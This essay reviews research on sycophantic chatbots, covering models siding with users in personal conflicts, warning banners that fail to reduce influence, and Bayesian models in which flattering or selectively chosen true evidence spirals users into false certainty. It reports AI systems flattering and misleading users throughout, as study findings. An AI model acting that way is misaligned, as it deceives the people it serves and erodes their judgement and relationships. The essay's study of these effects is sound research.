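A briefing costs less than just-in-time warnings, and people can use it with any chatbot for as long as they remember it. The warnings appear only while the monitor is running, and neither team tested how people chose after the warnings stopped.

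## Warning labels on sycophantic chatbots

A shopping chatbot steers people towards something its owner wants to sell, while a sycophantic chatbot supports whatever the user already thinks. If someone complains that their sister overreacted, it may reply that their irritation is understandable and that they behaved reasonably.

Most of the defences tested so far are poorly suited to sycophancy, because the main claim in a sycophantic conversation is the user's own. Inoculation prepares people to refute a claim they disagree with, and an intent disclosure helps them discount a case for something they didn't already believe. To resist sycophancy, users have to doubt themselves while reading articulate assurances that they needn't. They may not notice the flattery either, since most people in *AI Watchdog* flagged no dark patterns.

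### What flattery does to a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 leading models side with the user. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing only posts where the forum had decided that they were. The models still endorsed the person's actions in 51% of cases on average.

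The researchers then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, people imagined being the person in such a conflict and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an approving or disapproving chatbot, over eight turns. Everyone then rated how right they had been and how willing they were to make amends, for instance by apologising. The table shows how much higher or lower these seven-point ratings were after approval than after disapproval.

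| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or neutral tone | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, with a reply labelled as human or AI | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller for real conflicts, but one short conversation still made a clear difference. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had met with disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had met with approval.

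People rated the approving chatbot's replies as higher in quality, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again, which gives companies little reason to make their chatbots franker. People trusted a reply less when they believed it came from an AI rather than a person, but it influenced them just as much, which was an early sign that labels might not help.

These experiments had no neutral chatbot, because people often took replies meant to be neutral as approval. The one-point gap in the live chat could therefore come from flattery making people surer of themselves, criticism making them less sure, or both.

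### Four versions of a banner

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used the same live chat to test warnings on 2,610 people. Everyone discussed a real conflict for eight turns with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified. The researchers varied only the banner, which stayed on screen above the chat throughout.

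One group saw no banner. A second read that the chatbot was AI, not human. A third read that it was AI and "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The fourth read the third group's warning plus a sentence saying this had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being. The table gives each banner's effect compared with no banner, as Cohen's *d*, with 95% confidence intervals for the last two rows.

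| Measure | AI label | Sycophancy warning | Sycophancy warning with harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's integrity | No clear effect | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its competence | No clear effect | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | No clear effect | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | No clear effect | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Feeling in the right | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
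| Willingness to make amends | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

The plain AI label had no detectable effect on any measured outcome. Both explicit warnings made people slightly more critical of the chatbot, but neither clearly changed how people saw their own behaviour or what they intended to do about it. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings may give a false sense of protection.

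They cite a similar finding from Marvel and Ju's *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models* (2026), in which warning labels didn't reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic AI causes in political discussions. Despite the word "inoculating" in the title, this finding concerns a warning, so it leaves open whether people would do better after a lesson in which they practised catching a flattering chatbot.

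### What the intervals leave open

The explicit warnings lowered the chatbot's perceived objectivity by 0.11 and people's feeling of being in the right by 0.08 or 0.09. Only the effect on objectivity is statistically significant, but the estimates are too similar to be strong evidence that warnings change how people perceive the chatbot without changing how much it influences them.

Ibrahim and colleagues also decided in advance to conclude that a banner didn't meaningfully reduce the chatbot's influence if the confidence interval ruled out an improvement of 0.15 or more. They tested the two explicit warnings on two outcomes each. Of these four results, only the longer warning's effect on willingness to make amends met the criterion, and the other three are inconclusive.

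Comparing the warnings' effects with the harm they were meant to prevent further supports the researchers' conclusion. Cheng and colleagues' confidence intervals imply that sycophancy in the live chat raised participants' trust in the chatbot's integrity by about *d* = 0.27 and their feeling of being in the right by about *d* = 0.63. The shorter warning therefore offset about two-thirds of the extra trust but only about an eighth of the extra feeling of being right.

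Based on the intervals, either explicit warning could have offset up to about a third of that feeling, but not half, which is roughly the reduction the best warning achieved before political conversations. The results on making amends are less certain. Sycophancy lowered willingness to make amends by about 0.26, and the shorter warning could have offset anywhere from none to two-thirds of that drop.

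These shares are rough because they come from two separate experiments and attribute the whole gap between approval and disapproval to flattery. If much of the gap came from the disapproving chatbot making people reconsider, the warnings had a smaller effect of flattery to counteract. A warning can make people discount praise but can't supply the criticism a franker adviser would have offered.

Including a neutral chatbot would help to separate the two. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compares a sycophantic AI with a neutral one that presents several perspectives, and two of its studies add an AI that challenges the user. Nobody has yet tested warnings with all three kinds of chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues didn't test their banners on a frank chatbot either, so a warning might also lead people to dismiss criticism they need to hear.

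### Why flattery might survive a warning

One possible reason is that flattery can influence people's behaviour even when they recognise it as insincere. Ibrahim and colleagues cite *Insincere Flattery Actually Works* (Chan and Sengupta, 2010), which found this effect. On this account, people consciously discount the compliment but still feel a more automatic liking for whoever gave it.

The banner experiment offers some support for this, because none of the banners changed how understood, validated and cared for people felt. If sycophancy works mainly through those feelings, a warning about the chatbot's accuracy won't stop it. But the experiment didn't vary how understood people felt, so it can't show that this feeling caused the change in judgement.

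People may also have thought that the warning was meant for somebody else. Research on the "third-person effect" finds that people readily believe a message sways others but doubt that it sways them. The bias blind spot, which the game *Missing* tries to reduce, is similar. "You" in the banner could mean any user, and someone who is sure they were right about their sister has no reason to think the warning applies to their conversation.

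Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest that a label could make people rely on the system more by giving them a false sense that they understand it. This is the weakest of their explanations. One of the two studies they cite for it is the Estonian trial by Puppart and Aru, in which the lesson made pupils rely on ChatGPT less.

A simpler explanation is that the warning didn't give people the other person's side of the story, which they most needed. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their perspective. Someone who takes the warning seriously knows that the chatbot might be wrong, but still has only their own account of the quarrel to judge by.

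*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which some people became more sceptical once they detected sycophancy, while others accepted it. One participant described a chatbot as "manipulating you, just not in a bad way".

### How agreement misleads a careful reasoner

Sycophancy could mislead people even if they had no vanity. Batista and Griffiths (2026) show this in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* with an imaginary user who updates their beliefs perfectly by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

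The user has several hypotheses about something and gives each a probability, *p*(*h*). They tell the chatbot which one they have in mind, and the chatbot replies with a relevant example. An honest chatbot draws its examples from the world as it is, so the user gradually moves towards the truth. A sycophantic chatbot picks examples that would be typical if the user's hypothesis were true. The user doesn't know this and treats each example as new evidence.

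Users name each hypothesis about as often as they believe it, so the examples arrive in just the proportions that their existing beliefs predict. Such evidence can't teach them anything on average:

average of *p*(*h* | example) = *p*(*h*)

Each user still becomes more confident. Suppose 100 users all start 70% sure of the right explanation and 30% sure of a wrong one. After a long conversation with this chatbot, about 70 of them will be nearly certain of the right explanation and about 30 nearly certain of the wrong one. The group's average confidence in the right explanation will still be about 70%.

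Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a version of a classic puzzle by Peter Wason. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, they told a chatbot their best guess and how sure they were, and the chatbot showed them three more numbers that fitted the rule. Someone who guessed "going up by two" might see 8, 10, 12, which fits the guess, or 2, 8, 14, which doesn't.

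| How the chatbot chose its examples | Found the rule | Change in confidence, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list that fitted the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| No instruction, but told to praise the user | 11.8% | not reported |
| To confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instruction (ordinary GPT-5.1) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People using the ordinary chatbot found the rule about as rarely as people using the one instructed to confirm their guesses. The examples they saw made the difference. Praise doesn't seem to have been the problem, since people with the flattering chatbot found the rule at least as often as people with the ordinary one. A user watching for compliments could easily miss the effect of the examples.

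Random examples made people much less confident, which was appropriate, because 70% of the people who saw them still had the wrong rule. In that group, 16% left before giving a final rating, compared with 2% of the group whose guesses the chatbot confirmed, so the exact figures are a little uncertain. Number puzzles also differ greatly from family quarrels, where people care about the answer and have other sources of evidence.

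### What a warned reasoner would do

The user in that analysis doesn't suspect anything. Chandra and colleagues built a similar model to find out what happens when the user is suspicious. They studied delusional spiralling, in which people become dangerously confident of outlandish beliefs over long conversations with a chatbot.

In the model, a user wonders whether a vaccine is dangerous. The vaccine is safe, and 60% of relevant news items suggest this, while the rest suggest it is dangerous. In each round, the user voices an opinion, and the chatbot looks at two news items and mentions one. An impartial chatbot picks at random, so it mentions an alarming item 40% of the time. A sycophantic chatbot that never lies can still pick whichever item suits the user. If the user has just voiced a worry, it can mention an alarming item whenever at least one of the two is alarming, which happens 64%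 of the time (1 − 0.6 × 0.6).

An unsuspecting user treats each alarming item as random news. The first moves them from 50% to 60% sure that the vaccine is dangerous, and a second moves them to 69%. They are then more likely to voice a worry in the next round, which brings more alarming news. Although every item is true, once they have heard 12 more alarming items than reassuring ones, they are over 99% sure of something false.

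Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy, and counted how often users became at least 99% sure of the falsehood. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it happened in half of the conversations with a chatbot that always flattered and could invent evidence. Restricting the chatbot to true statements reduced the risk, but it still rose with sycophancy.

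They then gave the user a perfect warning. This user knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and exactly how a sycophantic chatbot picks its replies, and works out from the conversation how often it is doing so. Users like this became deluded much less often, but sycophancy could still mislead them. When the chatbot could invent evidence, the danger was greatest at low and moderate levels of sycophancy, because users quickly detected heavy flattery. When it could only select true statements, the danger kept rising with sycophancy. Selected truths also misled these users more effectively than invented evidence did, probably because they are harder to detect.

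Knowing about the chatbot's sycophancy removes most of the danger in the model, although the title's "even in ideal Bayesians" could suggest that such knowledge is of little use. Because of how Bayesian reasoning works, a user who starts at 50% and understands the chatbot correctly will become 99% sure of a falsehood in at most about 1% of conversations, averaged over all the levels of sycophancy they thought possible. That is far better than 50%, though Chandra and colleagues point out that even a small risk matters when a billion people use chatbots.

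Ibrahim and colleagues' participants were in a much weaker position than this ideal user. They knew that the chatbot might agree with them when they were wrong, but not how often, and they had eight turns to find out. They probably also defended the same side throughout, so if they were right, they couldn't tell whether the chatbot would have agreed with the other side too.

Users can check whether a chatbot is just agreeing with them by changing what they say. Batista and Griffiths note that a chatbot will tend to agree whether someone asks if films are getting longer or shorter. The person who quarrelled with their sister could start a new chat and describe the quarrel as the sister would. If the chatbot now sides with the sister, its earlier support meant very little. A teacher could demonstrate this in five minutes, but none of these experiments tested whether people would then do it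 during a real argument.

Ordinary chatbots may also do less harm than these models suggest, because they mix flattery with useful information. In Schwardmann (2026), *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, 1,500 people made choices in 30 kinds of task, and AI advice on average moved them away from their initial leanings, contrary to most surveyed experts' predictions. The AI was measurably sycophantic, and making it more sycophantic weakened the benefit. Participants also didn't prefer the more sycophantic version, which conflicts with Cheng and colleagues' results. The results may differ because the studies made different comparisons, since people might prefer approval to disapproval without wanting ever more of it.

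### Changing the question or the chatbot

Users can make a chatbot less sycophantic by changing how they write to it. *Ask don't tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues) found that turning a statement into a question reduced sycophancy more than telling the model not to be sycophantic. According to the UK AI Security Institute's summary of the work, also titled *Ask Don't Tell*, models were more sycophantic when users sounded certain, and more sycophantic about relationships than about medical topics. "Was I unfair to my sister?" should therefore get a franker answer than "I was right to be annoyed with my sister."

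Asking open questions is a more promising skill to teach than distrust, because it improves the advice and doesn't depend on people resisting it. But it requires people to ask such questions when they feel most certain. Koyuturk and colleagues, whose prompting course also improved an AI's advice, concluded that such training may not be enough and that the systems need to change.

Ibrahim and colleagues also favour changing the model. They suggest chatbots that offer several perspectives, or that ask questions to help people think a situation through before the chatbot gives a verdict. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Right vs. Being Right*, likewise call for "calibrated friction" when people discuss moral decisions with an AI.

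The obstacle to making chatbots less sycophantic is that users may like them less. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) repeatedly challenged GPT-5.4-mini's answers. Under this pressure, the model answered 81.9% of questions correctly when instructed to put accuracy above agreement, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version. But people who talked to the accurate version found it less respectful and less satisfying than the ordinary one, and trusted it less.

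In the same study, 200 people discussed policy questions with one of four versions of the model. The version made no clear difference to how often people changed their opinions, but with only about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a fair-sized effect. People who talked to the accurate version were more likely to lose confidence than those who talked to the ordinary one.

However, more flattery doesn't always increase trust. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, Yu and Rau (2026) had people rate replies with five levels of validation. Trust rose at first, then fell as the validation became excessive. A company could therefore tone down the most blatant flattery without losing users, but moderate flattery, which people trusted most, would be harder to give up.

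Georgetown Law (2025) doubts that companies will make such changes voluntarily, because they profit from chatbots that people enjoy. Its proposals for policymakers include recalling chatbots whose makers can't stem dangerous sycophancy, as other industries recall faulty products, and ending the use of children's data to make money.

Ibrahim and colleagues cite two measures on AI companions: California's Senate Bill 243, which became law in October 2025, and New York's Senate Bill S9051B. They say recent proposals focus on simply disclosing that the chatbot is an AI, but a banner doing this made no detectable difference in their experiment. The New York bill seems to go further, since its title refers to prohibiting features considered unsafe for minors. If those features came to include sycophancy, companies would have to change the chatbot itself.

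These measures are mainly meant to protect minors, but most people in the banner experiment were between 25 and 44 and had a single conversation with a chatbot they had never used before. A warning might work differently on a teenager who talks to the same companion chatbot every night. The explicit warnings made people slightly less inclined to use the chatbot again, which could matter more for that teenager than any effect on a single quarrel.
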